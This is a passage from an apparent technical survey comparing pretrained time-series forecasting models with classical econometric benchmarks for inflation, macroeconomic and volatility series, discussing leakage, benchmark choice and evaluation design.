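ARIMA's error was 12% higher than TimesFM-3's with two years of data, 6% higher with four years and 1% higher with the full history. We would expect the gap to shrink this way if the pretrained model's advantage comes from avoiding estimation noise. Averaging the Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts closed most of the gap once four years of data were available. Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the gap with two years of data was significant, and they can't rule out that M4 data leaked into some of the models' training. Shortening the history makes leakage somewhat less of a problem, because the input no longer matches the full series that might be in the training data.

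The cleanest test on real data uses figures that appeared after developers collected the models' training data. Ebrahim and colleagues used 101 monthly US economic series from FRED-MD, a public macroeconomic database. Each method received the 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 |
| Average of three classical methods | 0.556 | 0.445 |
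| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 |

ARIMA had the lowest mean error, but its lead over TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. The means differ more than the medians because TimesFM-3 made large errors on a few series. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. A serious weakness of the test is that all the forecasts start from the same month. The 101 series went through the same 18 months of economic history, so they provide much less evidence than 101 independent tests. Still, TimesFM-3 had no visible advantage on these long macroeconomic series once leakage was impossible.

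Pretrained models take little compute to run. On seasonal series with 96 observations, automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, and TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds using 12 processor threads. The licence for TimesFM-3's weights forbids commercial use, but companies can use Chronos-2 or TimesFM-2.5.

### MACROCAST: a model trained only on simulated data

Carriero and colleagues took another approach to leakage by building a pretrained model, MACROCAST, whose training data could not include real future data. It is a recurrent network with only one million coefficients. They first trained it for about 28 hours on roughly ten million artificial series with trends, cycles, spikes and sudden breaks.

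They then adapted it separately for each forecast date. For a forecast made in March 2008, for example, they used the version of the US data available that month, called a vintage. They fitted autoregressions, factor models and Bayesian vector autoregressions to it, simulated new histories from these models, and added histories pieced together from random blocks of the actual data. Nine minutes of further training on these histories adapted MACROCAST to macroeconomic series. Its macroeconomic training therefore comes largely from the kinds of model it competes with.

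Carriero and colleagues tested forecasts from August 1999 to December 2024 for 123 monthly US series, with an AR(1) as the benchmark. They scored the forecasts against the figures published about six months after each target date. The table gives the median RMSE ratio across the series.

| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
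| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

The first column is for forecasts one step beyond the last available data (h=1 in earlier sections). The "1 month" column is for forecasts two steps beyond.

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for 86% of the series at one month and about 75% at twelve, but its typical gain was only 3% at one month and less than 1% at twelve. Gains varied widely across series. For payroll employment, its error was 25% lower than the AR(1)'s at one month and 10% lower at twelve. For industrial production, it was about 1% lower at one month and no lower at twelve. The gains were concentrated in bad times, especially the 2001 recession and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. During calm expansions, the AR(1) was hard to beat. MACROCAST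 also did worse than the AR(1) on the Federal Reserve's policy rate in 2022–2023, when the rate rose steadily.

MACROCAST matched Chronos-2 overall without any leakage, so leakage isn't necessary for this accuracy, though Chronos-2 may still have some. Chronos-2 was much better at forecasting housing starts and permits, where its ratio was 0.88 at one month and 0.76 at twelve. Carriero and colleagues note that its larger training set could explain part of that lead.

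### Why these gains are largest at short horizons

In several of the inflation studies, simple models were competitive with machine learning at one month, but machine learning did better at longer horizons. MACROCAST shows the opposite pattern, and much of that is due to how the test was designed.

One reason is that, for most series, Carriero and colleagues forecast the change in a single month, even when that month is a year away. Hardly any information available today helps predict how much industrial production will rise in one particular month a year from now, so every model forecasts roughly the average and the ratios approach 1. Many of the inflation studies instead forecast the year-on-year rate or average inflation over the whole period. Those targets combine many monthly changes, so small but persistent gains accumulate. The housing results fit this explanation, because the test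 used the level of housing starts instead of the change, and the gains grew with the horizon.

The AR(1) benchmark is another reason. It has one lag and no moving-average term, and most price series in the test are changes in the monthly inflation rate. Such a series tends to reverse itself, because a one-off price spike raises inflation one month and lowers it the next. A moving-average model describes this well:

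zₜ = εₜ − 0.9εₜ₋₁

The best forecast one step ahead uses the last shock and has an error variance of σ². An AR(1) can only approximate this. Its coefficient is the correlation between neighbouring values, which is −0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about −0.50, and its error variance is

σ²(1 + 0.9²)(1 − 0.50²) ≈ 1.36σ²

From two steps ahead, the last shock no longer helps, and the best forecast of z is zero. An iterated AR(1) still forecasts a small movement in z, which is just noise. The resulting RMSE ratios are:

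| Steps beyond the last data | Best forecast relative to the AR(1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.00 |

For the 18 price series, MACROCAST's median ratio was 0.962 at one month (two steps beyond the data) and about 0.998 from three months on. A plain ARIMA model with a moving-average term would probably show nearly the same pattern. MACROCAST's price results may therefore show little more than Marcellino and colleagues' study of autoregressions already implied, that a short autoregression is a weak benchmark for such series.

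This can't explain all of the gains, because payroll employment isn't a self-reversing series and the gains there lasted for a year. The vector autoregression, which uses six lags and many series, also cut the payroll error by about 15% at one month, so longer lags or other data explain part of the gain. MACROCAST still did clearly better than the vector autoregression.

The pandemic may also have made the benchmark's forecasts worse. Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts for January to June 2020, but the extreme figures from those months were still inputs to later forecasts, and an AR(1) has no protection against such outliers. The published ratios don't show how much this matters. A comparison that ended in 2019 would settle it.

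### Volatility of 50 assets

Brini compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones on forecasts of daily realised volatility at horizons of 1, 5 and 22 trading days. The data covered 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Realised volatility is the square root of the sum of an asset's squared five-minute returns over a day. It is persistent and eventually returns to normal, so past values help predict future ones.

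The main benchmark, Log-HAR, is a simple univariate regression. It forecasts the logarithm of tomorrow's volatility from the logarithms of today's volatility and its averages over the last week and month. This amounts to a 22-day autoregression with four coefficients. Brini re-estimated it every day on the latest 1,000 days.

The error measure, QLIKE, compares the forecast variance F with the actual variance V:

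V/F − log(V/F) − 1

The loss function penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high. The loss is 0.31 if the actual variance is twice the forecast and 0.19 if it is half the forecast. The table gives the loss relative to Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets.

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA on log volatility | 1.006 | 1.051 | 1.133 |
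| TTM (pretrained) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial (pretrained) | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 (pretrained) | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama (pretrained) | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Six of the nine pretrained models failed to beat Log-HAR at any horizon. TimesFM-2.5, with about 200 million coefficients, was almost exactly as accurate as the ARMA model at all three horizons. Only TTM, the smallest of the nine with fewer than a million coefficients, won consistently. Its lead was under 2%, and at one and five days the lead disappeared when Brini corrected the average level of every model's forecasts. For an investor who keeps a portfolio's volatility constant, the lead would be worth a few hundredths of a percent a year before trading costs.

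The long histories help explain why the pretrained models gained so little. By the rule of thumb from the earlier example, estimating four coefficients from 1,000 observations adds only about 0.4% to the one-step-ahead squared error, so a pretrained model has almost no estimation noise to avoid. Estimation noise is much larger with 24 months of data.

Most of the pretrained models also fell further behind as the horizon grew. The error measure, QLIKE, may be part of the reason. It penalizes variance forecasts that are too low, which these models tended to produce, and several of them beat Log-HAR on ordinary squared error.

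Leakage probably doesn't explain TTM's lead. Brini argues that it would probably have helped many of the models, especially the largest, but most of them lost and the smallest won. According to the developers' documentation, the training data also contained few financial series, although this can't be verified for some models.

TTM and Log-HAR made different errors, so averaging their forecasts worked well. The average was as accurate as the best single model, and at each of the three horizons it was statistically indistinguishable from the best model for at least 98% of the assets.

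## How the choice of benchmark changes the verdict

At horizons beyond one day in Brini's volatility test, TimesFM-2.5 lost to Log-HAR but tied with ARMA. Many studies include only one or two benchmarks, so their conclusions depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

### One model against eight opponents

Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with an unusually wide range of other methods on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. Every method used the full history to forecast the official 18-month test period. The table gives the OWA, the M4 score, where lower is better.

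| Opponent | OWA | TimesFM-3 (0.862) against this opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 | 26% better |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | 14% better |
| Theta | 0.926 | 7% better |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.900 | 4% better |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 | 3% better |
| Average of the previous three | 0.868 | level |
| Smyl's hybrid (M4 winner) | 0.848 | 2% worse |
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.831 | 4% worse |

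On a series that grows by 5% a year, the seasonal naive forecast is about 5% too low in the first year and 10% too low in the second. Most M4 series have strong trends, so this benchmark is very easy to beat. Naive2 removes the seasonal pattern, carries the latest value forward and puts the pattern back. Its OWA is exactly 1 because the M4 organisers divide every method's errors by those of Naive2. Researchers sometimes call Naive2 "seasonal naive" too, so a reported gain over "seasonal naive" could be over either benchmark.

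TimesFM-3's developers could therefore truthfully report a 26% improvement, although the model loses to FFORMA, the learned combination by Montero-Manso and colleagues from 2018. The gaps at the bottom of the table are less certain than those at the top. On this sample, the M4 entries' scores differ from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03, about the size of FFORMA's lead. The sample also contains a larger share of long series than M4 as a whole.

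The average of three classical methods is the cheapest of the strong opponents. It scored better than any of its three members because their errors partly cancel. If three forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.8, the error variance of the average is

σ²(1 + 2 × 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.87σ²

which makes its RMSE about 7% lower than that of each forecast alone.

Ebrahim and colleagues expected this average of three methods to be the hardest classical benchmark to beat on their simulated series too, but it was one of the easier ones. Over the 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than the average in 27 and less accurate in 3. It was about as accurate as ARIMA. The average did badly because it includes Theta, which assumes a fixed seasonal pattern, and the pattern drifted in some of the simulated series. On seasonal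 ARIMA series with 200 observations, MASE was 4.16 for Theta, 0.89 for ARIMA and 1.70 for the average.

### The same method in two software packages

The classical forecasts in these tests came from the Python package StatsForecast at its default settings. As a check, Ebrahim and colleagues refitted the seasonal series with *forecast*, the R package that contains Hyndman and Khandakar's original procedure. The table gives the MASE on the simulated seasonal ARIMA series.

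| Method | Observations | StatsForecast | R package | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 48 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 96 | 2.41 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Exponential smoothing | 200 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| ARIMA | 24 | 2.28 | 2.87 | 1.32 |
| ARIMA | 96 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 |

With 96 observations, TimesFM-3's error was 53% lower than that of exponential smoothing in StatsForecast, but 8% higher than that of exponential smoothing in the R package. Both packages fitted the same kind of model to the same 200 series. The difference came from the seasonal smoothing parameter, which sets how quickly the estimated seasonal pattern can change. StatsForecast's optimiser stopped at a value near zero, which keeps the pattern almost fixed, while the R package found a high value that fitted the data much better.

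A researcher could have caught this without a second package. Exponential smoothing's error rose when the series grew from 48 to 96 observations and then fell by more than half at 200, which makes little sense if the method was working properly. The seasonal naive forecast also scored 1.01 at 96 observations, far better than a model that was supposed to capture seasonality.

Such failures seem to be rare. With 48 or more observations, the ARIMA scores from the two packages differed by about 2% at most. But researchers can also weaken a benchmark through its settings, as *ModelRadar* did by cutting the ARIMA search short. Readers cannot check for this if a paper reports only "ARIMA", without the package, version and search limits.

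### The random walk that beat the Phillips curve

Economists went through a similar dispute over the Phillips curve, the idea that low unemployment tends to push inflation up. During the 1990s, they usually judged Phillips-curve forecasts against an autoregression. Atkeson and Ohanian, in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, a 2001 article, used an even simpler opponent, which forecasts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. With quarterly inflation π at an annual rate, the forecast for the next four quarters is

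(πₜ + πₜ₋₁ + πₜ₋₂ + πₜ₋₃)/4

Stock and Watson report in their survey of this literature, *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, that Atkeson and Ohanian tested 264 versions of the Phillips curve against their random-walk benchmark on US data from 1984 to 1999. The ratio of each version's RMSE to the benchmark's ranged from 0.99 to 1.94, so the best version reduced the error by 1% and the worst nearly doubled it. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts were also less accurate than the benchmark.

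Some studies appear to contradict each other because they used different benchmarks. In 1999, Stock and Watson found that an index built from 85 measures of economic activity improved inflation forecasts, including after 1984. Atkeson and Ohanian later tested an index built in nearly the same way and found that it did not help. The test periods overlapped heavily, but Stock and Watson had compared their index with an autoregression, which was a weaker benchmark in those years than the one Atkeson and Ohanian used.

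This also makes it hard to average results across studies. The survey describes a pooled analysis by Eichmeier and Ziegler (2008), who collected 22,849 RMSE ratios for inflation from studies of factor models and concluded that these models are slightly more accurate than the benchmarks. They allowed for the type of benchmark, but not for how the same benchmark can be strong in one decade and weak in the next.

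### A benchmark that adapts

Atkeson and Ohanian's random walk is a poor benchmark in some settings. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, found that it did well only from 1984 onward and only at horizons of about a year or more. Its RMSE one quarter ahead was 10% higher than an autoregression's in 1984–2004 and 40% higher in 1970–1983.

To explain this, they split inflation into a slow trend, τ, and temporary noise, η:

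πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The trend follows a random walk, so the best forecast for any future quarter is the current estimate of the trend. That estimate depends on the variances of the trend shock ε and the temporary shock η. If ε has a much larger variance than η, a jump in inflation is probably a change in the trend, and the forecast should follow it. If η has the larger variance, the jump is probably noise.

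When both variances are constant, the model is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1), or simple exponential smoothing:

πₜ − πₜ₋₁ = aₜ − θaₜ₋₁

The two forms are linked by

σ²(ε)/σ²(η) = (1 − θ)²/θ

The forecast puts a weight of 1 − θ on the latest quarter, and each earlier quarter gets θ times the weight of the one after it. For the US GDP price index before 1984, Stock and Watson estimated standard deviations of 0.91 for the trend shock and 0.66 for the noise, which gives θ = 0.28. After 1984, the standard deviation of the trend shock fell to 0.26 while that of the noise hardly changed, which gives θ = 0.66.

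| Quarter | Atkeson–Ohanian | Best weights, 1960–1983 | Best weights, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 25% | 72.5% | 34.4% |
| One earlier | 25% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| Two earlier | 25% | 5.5% | 14.8% |
| Three earlier | 25% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| All older quarters | 0% | 0.6% | 18.5% |

The random walk forecasts inflation by weighting the last four quarters equally. These weights are fairly close to the best ones after 1984, but before then they put far too little weight on the latest quarter, so the forecasts adjusted slowly when inflation changed.

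Stock and Watson then let both variances change over time. The logarithm of each variance follows its own random walk:

ln σ²(η)ₜ = ln σ²(η)ₜ₋₁ + ν(η)ₜ

ln σ²(ε)ₜ = ln σ²(ε)ₜ₋₁ + ν(ε)ₜ

The unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility (UC-SV) works like exponential smoothing that adjusts its weights as inflation becomes more or less stable. A single number, γ, sets how quickly the model's variances can change. A simpler alternative is to re-estimate an ARIMA(0,1,1) every quarter on the latest ten years of data.

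The next table compares a standard Phillips-curve model that uses the unemployment rate with four univariate benchmarks. The entries are the model's RMSE ratios against each benchmark, calculated from the mean squared errors in the 2007 article.

| Period | Quarters ahead | Autoregression | Atkeson–Ohanian | Rolling ARIMA(0,1,1) | UC-SV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1983 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
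| 1970–1983 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 1970–1983 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1984–2004 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1984–2004 | 4 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 1984–2004 | 8 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

In the first row, the Phillips curve is 34% better than one univariate forecast and 5% worse than another. Its good reputation from the 1970s comes partly from comparing it with an autoregression. At horizons of up to a year, the ARIMA(0,1,1) was slightly more accurate than the Phillips curve even then. But the Phillips curve beat every benchmark at two years in 1970–1983, and it did much worse than every benchmark at one and two years after 1984. The UC-SV column slightly understates the Phillips curve's relative accuracy, because Stock and Watson set γ using the full dataset. The rolling ARIMA didn't have this advantage and gives nearly the same results.

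Stock and Watson recommend against any benchmark with fixed weights, because the best weights have changed before. In 1977, Nelson and Schwert published a model of monthly inflation that they had estimated on data from 1953 to 1971. It forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the trend in inflation was much more volatile than in those data. In Stock and Watson's results, the same coefficients gave the best forecasts after 1984 in 11 of 16 combinations of price index and horizon.

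Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026), in *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, tested 3,968 random combinations of factors on US core inflation from 1983 to 2025. Phillips curves that condense several variables into unobserved factors reliably beat traditional ones six to eight quarters ahead and had a better chance of beating a univariate benchmark. Adding a moving-average term made all the Phillips curves more accurate, so part of their earlier disadvantage against such benchmarks came from how economists modelled inflation's own past.

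### What a short autoregression leaves out

The table shows how much less accurate an autoregression fitted to the changes is one step ahead when the true process is ARIMA(0,1,1). It assumes that the forecaster knows the best coefficients for each number of lags.

| θ | 1 lag | 2 lags | 4 lags | 12 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (US inflation before 1984) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.66 (US inflation after 1984) | 6.3% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
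| 0.90 | 16.7% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

An AR(1) was therefore almost perfect for quarterly inflation in the 1970s but clearly too simple by the 1990s. Monthly inflation is noisier and has a larger θ, which Nelson and Schwert estimated at 0.89, close to the value in the last row.

Adding lags also adds estimation noise. By the earlier rule of thumb, estimating coefficients on twelve lags from 100 observations raises the RMSE by about 6%. With θ = 0.9 and 100 observations, seven or eight lags work best, but the forecasts are still about 5% less accurate than those of an ARIMA(0,1,1), which has only one coefficient. Stock and Watson add that estimates of autoregressive coefficients tend to be too close to zero, and that this bias grows with θ.

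A machine-learning model that learned to average the past year of monthly inflation could beat every autoregression by about 5% in this example. The researcher might attribute the gain to nonlinearity or extra predictors, although exponential smoothing would have done just as well.

Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017) test this directly in a working paper, *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*. They forecast US consumer prices and other series from 1970 to 2014, estimating each model on roughly the previous ten years of monthly data. Their benchmark is an autoregression fitted directly to each horizon, with lags chosen automatically. They also include an ARMA(1,1), which has one lag and one moving-average term. They justify including it on theoretical grounds, arguing that if a few common factors drive many series, each series taken alone follows an ARMA process.

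For prices, the target is the change in the monthly inflation rate between now and the month being forecast. The table gives RMSEs relative to the autoregression's, converted from the reported ratios of mean squared errors.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Autoregression with added factors | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
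| Average of many 20-predictor regressions | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Combination weighted by past accuracy | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

One month ahead, all three models with many predictors beat the autoregression by 1% to 3% but lost to the ARMA(1,1) by 3% to 5%. Without the ARMA comparison, a paper could have presented them as small successes. At three and six months, the ARMA was clearly ahead of every other model, and the results for core inflation were similar. The added factors were worth including only at twelve months.

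Leroux and colleagues suggest that inflation changes may have little to do with the other variables in their dataset, so large models would have many useless coefficients. A ten-year window makes this problem worse because it contains only about 120 observations.

The choice between the two univariate models mattered much less for industrial production. The ARMA(1,1) was 2% better than the autoregression at one month and 9% worse at twelve. The average of 20-predictor regressions beat the autoregression by 8% at one month and 20% at twelve, so it would have beaten either benchmark.

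### Volatility and stock returns

For volatility, how often researchers refit the benchmark matters as much as which benchmark they use. The standard benchmark is HAR, which is Brini's Log-HAR without the logarithms. In *HARd to Beat*, Audrino and Chassot (2024) compared HAR with machine-learning methods on 1,455 stocks, varying HAR's training window and how often they refitted it. With a well-chosen window and frequent refitting, HAR beat all the machine-learning models, even though these were extensively tuned and used the same predictors.

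Refitting matters because a benchmark fitted before a series changes level keeps reverting to the old level. Suppose daily log volatility follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.98, and the normal level of volatility rises from 1% to 1.5%. Starting from 1.5%, the old benchmark's forecast is less than 1% too low one day ahead, but about 14% too low 22 days ahead. A rival trained on newer data would seem especially good at long horizons, but refitting the benchmark on recent data would remove most of the gap.

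Stock returns are an unusual case, because there the simplest benchmark is also the hardest to beat. Researchers long judged return forecasts against each stock's historical average return. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared their models with a forecast of zero instead, using the measure

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)²/Σr²

Here r is a stock's monthly return minus the interest on cash, and r̂ is the forecast of r, so a model that always forecasts zero scores 0.

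The historical average is a weak opponent because individual stock returns are so noisy. Suppose a stock's true average return is 0.8% a month, with a standard deviation of 15%. Relative to forecasting the true average, forecasting zero raises the squared error by (0.8/15)², or 0.3%, while estimating the average from 60 months of data raises it by 1/60, or 1.7%. The historical average becomes the better forecast only after about 350 months (29 years). Until then, a model that always forecasts zero would appear to have predictive power. With 60 months of data, its R² against the historical average would be about 1.4%.

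The effect on real stocks was larger. Gu and colleagues report that using the historical average instead of zero as the benchmark would have raised the monthly R² of all their methods by about three percentage points. Their best neural network scored 0.40% against zero and would have scored about 3.4% against the historical average, nearly all of it because the historical average is a weaker benchmark.

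### A fair set of benchmarks

A complicated model can also be a weak benchmark. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, examined the usual benchmark for DSGE models, which derive forecasts for the whole economy from assumptions about how households and firms behave. That benchmark is a Bayesian vector autoregression with the same seven variables as the DSGE model. With two lags, it has 105 coefficients before shrinkage. In forecasts of the US economy from 1992 to 2007, it was typically less accurate than both a three-variable version without shrinkage and a plain autoregression. A DSGE model could therefore look good simply because the benchmark was too large for the data.

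Gürkaynak and colleagues also searched for one "model to beat" and did not find it. For output growth, an autoregression was usually best one quarter ahead and the DSGE model two years ahead, while for inflation the order was reversed. A fair comparison therefore needs several benchmarks. The evidence in this section suggests the following:

- The naive forecast and, for seasonal data, both Naive2 and the forecast that repeats the last year.
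- An automatic ARIMA or exponential smoothing model that can include a moving-average term, re-estimated as often as the new model.
- A simple average of two or three such models.
- The strongest simple rule known for that kind of series, such as UC-SV for inflation, HAR for volatility or zero for stock returns.
- A linear model with the same predictors as the new one, if the claim is that nonlinearity helps.

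Comparing a new model only with whichever of five benchmarks did best in a test puts the new model at a disadvantage, because the best benchmark's result will be partly luck. Suppose the five are equally accurate, but chance moves each one's measured RMSE by about 5% in a given test. If these chance effects are independent, the best of the five will look nearly 6% better than it really is, on average, and an equally accurate new model will seem to lose by that much. Real benchmarks tend to do well and badly on the same series, so the bias is usually smaller.

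On the simulated series, TimesFM-3 won 113 of its 180 one-at-a-time comparisons with the five classical methods and lost 19, with no significant difference in the rest. But against only the best classical method for each of the 36 combinations, it won 7 and lost 11. Ebrahim and colleagues treat the second result as descriptive because they identified the best method from the same forecasts they used for the test. To check for luck, they also chose the best method on half of the simulated series and measured the gap on the other half. TimesFM-3's worst error ratio hardly changed, from 1.31 to 1.32, so luck played little part with 200 series per combination. It would play a much larger part in a study of one country's inflation.

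Even if luck played no part, the forecaster would have had to know which classical method suited each series. ARIMA was the best of all the methods in 10 of the 36 combinations, the seasonal naive forecast in 4, and Theta, exponential smoothing and the average in 2 each. Comparisons with a fixed benchmark matter most to someone who has thousands of varied series and no time to examine them. For a central bank that has studied its inflation series for decades, the best classical method is a more realistic benchmark.

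Some benchmarks are indefensible because they rely on hindsight. Stock and Watson's survey cites Diron and Mojon's (2008) finding that a constant forecast of 2% beat both an autoregression and Atkeson and Ohanian's random walk for US core inflation two years ahead, from 1995 to 2007. But the Federal Reserve had no official target at the time, and the researchers chose 2% after seeing the data, so a forecaster in 1995 could not have known that it was the right number.

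Researchers can avoid most of this problem by naming their benchmarks before the test and reporting the results for all of them. They can also hold the benchmark to the same rules as the new model by choosing among the five methods at each forecast date based on past accuracy. They should apply the same discipline to machine-learning models, since they often try far more versions of those.

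## How the target, the test period and the statistical test change the verdict

Even with fair benchmarks, a forecaster must choose the target, the test years, the version of the data, and how large a difference in accuracy must be to count. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) held marketplace data fixed, varied one evaluation choice at a time and measured how much the winner changed. They argue that the winner often depends more on the test than on the methods. The same is true of much of the evidence on inflation.

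### Monthly, year-on-year or cumulative inflation

A forecast of "inflation in twelve months" can mean the price change in that single month, the total change between now and then, or the year-on-year rate. The year-on-year rate one month from now is roughly the sum of twelve monthly changes, eleven of which have already happened.

If monthly inflation averages 0.2% and varies around that average by pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best forecast for any future month is 0.2%.

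| Target | Standard deviation of the target | RMSE of the best forecast | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Year-on-year rate, 1 month ahead | 1.04 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Year-on-year rate, 6 months ahead | 1.04 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Year-on-year rate, 12 months ahead | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0% |
| Total inflation over the next 6 months | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0% |

One month ahead, forecasts of the monthly and the year-on-year rate have the same error, because next month's rate is the only unknown in both. Yet the year-on-year forecast seems to explain 92% of the variation in its target, even when the monthly changes are unpredictable noise. Any model that uses the series' past will therefore look strong on this target.

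The no-change forecast of the year-on-year rate is nevertheless a weak benchmark here. It assumes that the new month will match the month that drops out of the twelve-month window, which was itself noise. One month ahead, its error is √2 × 0.3 = 0.42, or 41% larger than the best forecast's, and this ratio holds at every horizon up to twelve months. The Dutch study's method of adding monthly forecasts to the known changes would therefore have a 29% smaller error than the no-change forecast even if its monthly forecasts had no predictive skill. Real monthly inflation is partly predictable, so the actual gap differs.

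Economists call the influence of the month that drops out of the year-on-year rate a base effect. SARIMA can capture it with a seasonal moving-average term, but an ARIMA with only a few lags fitted to year-on-year rates cannot. In *Inflation Forecasting in India*, Singh and Bhoi (2023) modelled quarterly price changes partly for this reason, then converted the forecasts to year-on-year rates.

As the MACROCAST results suggested, whether the target is a single month or a cumulative total matters most at long horizons. Suppose a predictor reveals a shift that pushes inflation in the same direction in each of the next twelve months and accounts for 10% of each month's variance. The table shows the RMSE of a model that uses this predictor divided by the RMSE of a benchmark that doesn't.

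| Months ahead | Rate in that single month | Total inflation up to that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Two researchers could run the same model on the same data and report gains of 5% and 35% at twelve months. The year-on-year rate gives the same ratios as the cumulative total if both forecasters use the known months correctly.

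### Before and after 2020

Several researchers have split their results at the pandemic, when inflation became much more volatile.

- **United Kingdom.** Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, used tens of thousands of individual price quotes a month. For each of 11 spending categories, they calculated statistics such as the share of prices that did not change and the spread of those that did. Boosted trees turned these into forecasts 1 to 24 months ahead. The benchmark was a strong one, a SARIMA model re-estimated every month on the latest ten years, with its orders chosen from past accuracy.
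- **United States.** Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the study in which Medeiros and colleagues found that a random forest beat all its rivals. They confirmed the result and then extended the data from January 2016 to October 2022.
- **Brazil.** *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (2023) compares models with the Focus survey of professional forecasters.
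- **India.** Das and Das compared a random forest with ARIMA in the study that Berben and colleagues review. (A neural network in the same study was ahead even without the pandemic years.)

| Country | Up to early 2020 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | SARIMA better at every horizon | Boosted trees better at nearly every horizon, most of all at long ones |
| United States | Random forest beats the benchmarks | Random forest "disappointing"; a stochastic volatility model and some boosted trees better |
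| Brazil | Models rarely beat the survey | Most models significantly better than the survey |
| India | ARIMA hard for the forest to beat | Forest clearly ahead once the test includes these years |

The pandemic helped machine learning in three of the four countries and hurt the best-known method in the fourth. In one study of Dutch inflation, several machine-learning models beat the benchmark for headline inflation before the pandemic but not over the full period, while the reverse was true for core inflation.

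A sudden change in inflation can favour either the machine-learning model or the benchmark. In an invented example, inflation measured every six months is 1, 5, 7, 9, 6, 3 and 3%. One forecaster always predicts no change over the next year. Another always predicts 2%, roughly as a random forest trained on years of low inflation would.

| Half-year | Inflation | No-change forecast from a year earlier | Its miss | Miss of the 2% forecast |
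|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

At the longer horizon, if the data end at the peak in half-year 4, the no-change forecast is more accurate than the constant forecast, with an RMSE of 5.1 against 6.1. If they end in half-year 7, the constant forecast is slightly more accurate, at 4.3 against 4.4, because the no-change forecast carried high inflation forward. Six months ahead, the no-change forecast is much more accurate over the whole episode, at 2.6 against 4.1. One surge can produce the familiar pattern in which the simple model is more accurate at the shorter horizon and its rival at the longer one, even though this rival uses no data.

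Differences in training history may also be part of the reason the forest did well in India and badly in the United States. Singh and Bhoi report that Indian inflation averaged 7.4% between 2012 and mid-2016 and 5.8% in the two years from April 2020. The Indian training data therefore included higher inflation from fairly recent years, whereas US inflation in 2022 was the highest in about forty years.

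Large shocks can also make extra data more useful. Chen and colleagues cite economic models in which adding individual price changes to aggregate figures helps predict inflation only when shocks are large. Their UK results are consistent with these models.

The samples used for such splits can be tiny. Singh and Bhoi tested quarterly forecasts from 2019 to early 2022. The table gives the RMSE of four univariate methods in percentage points.

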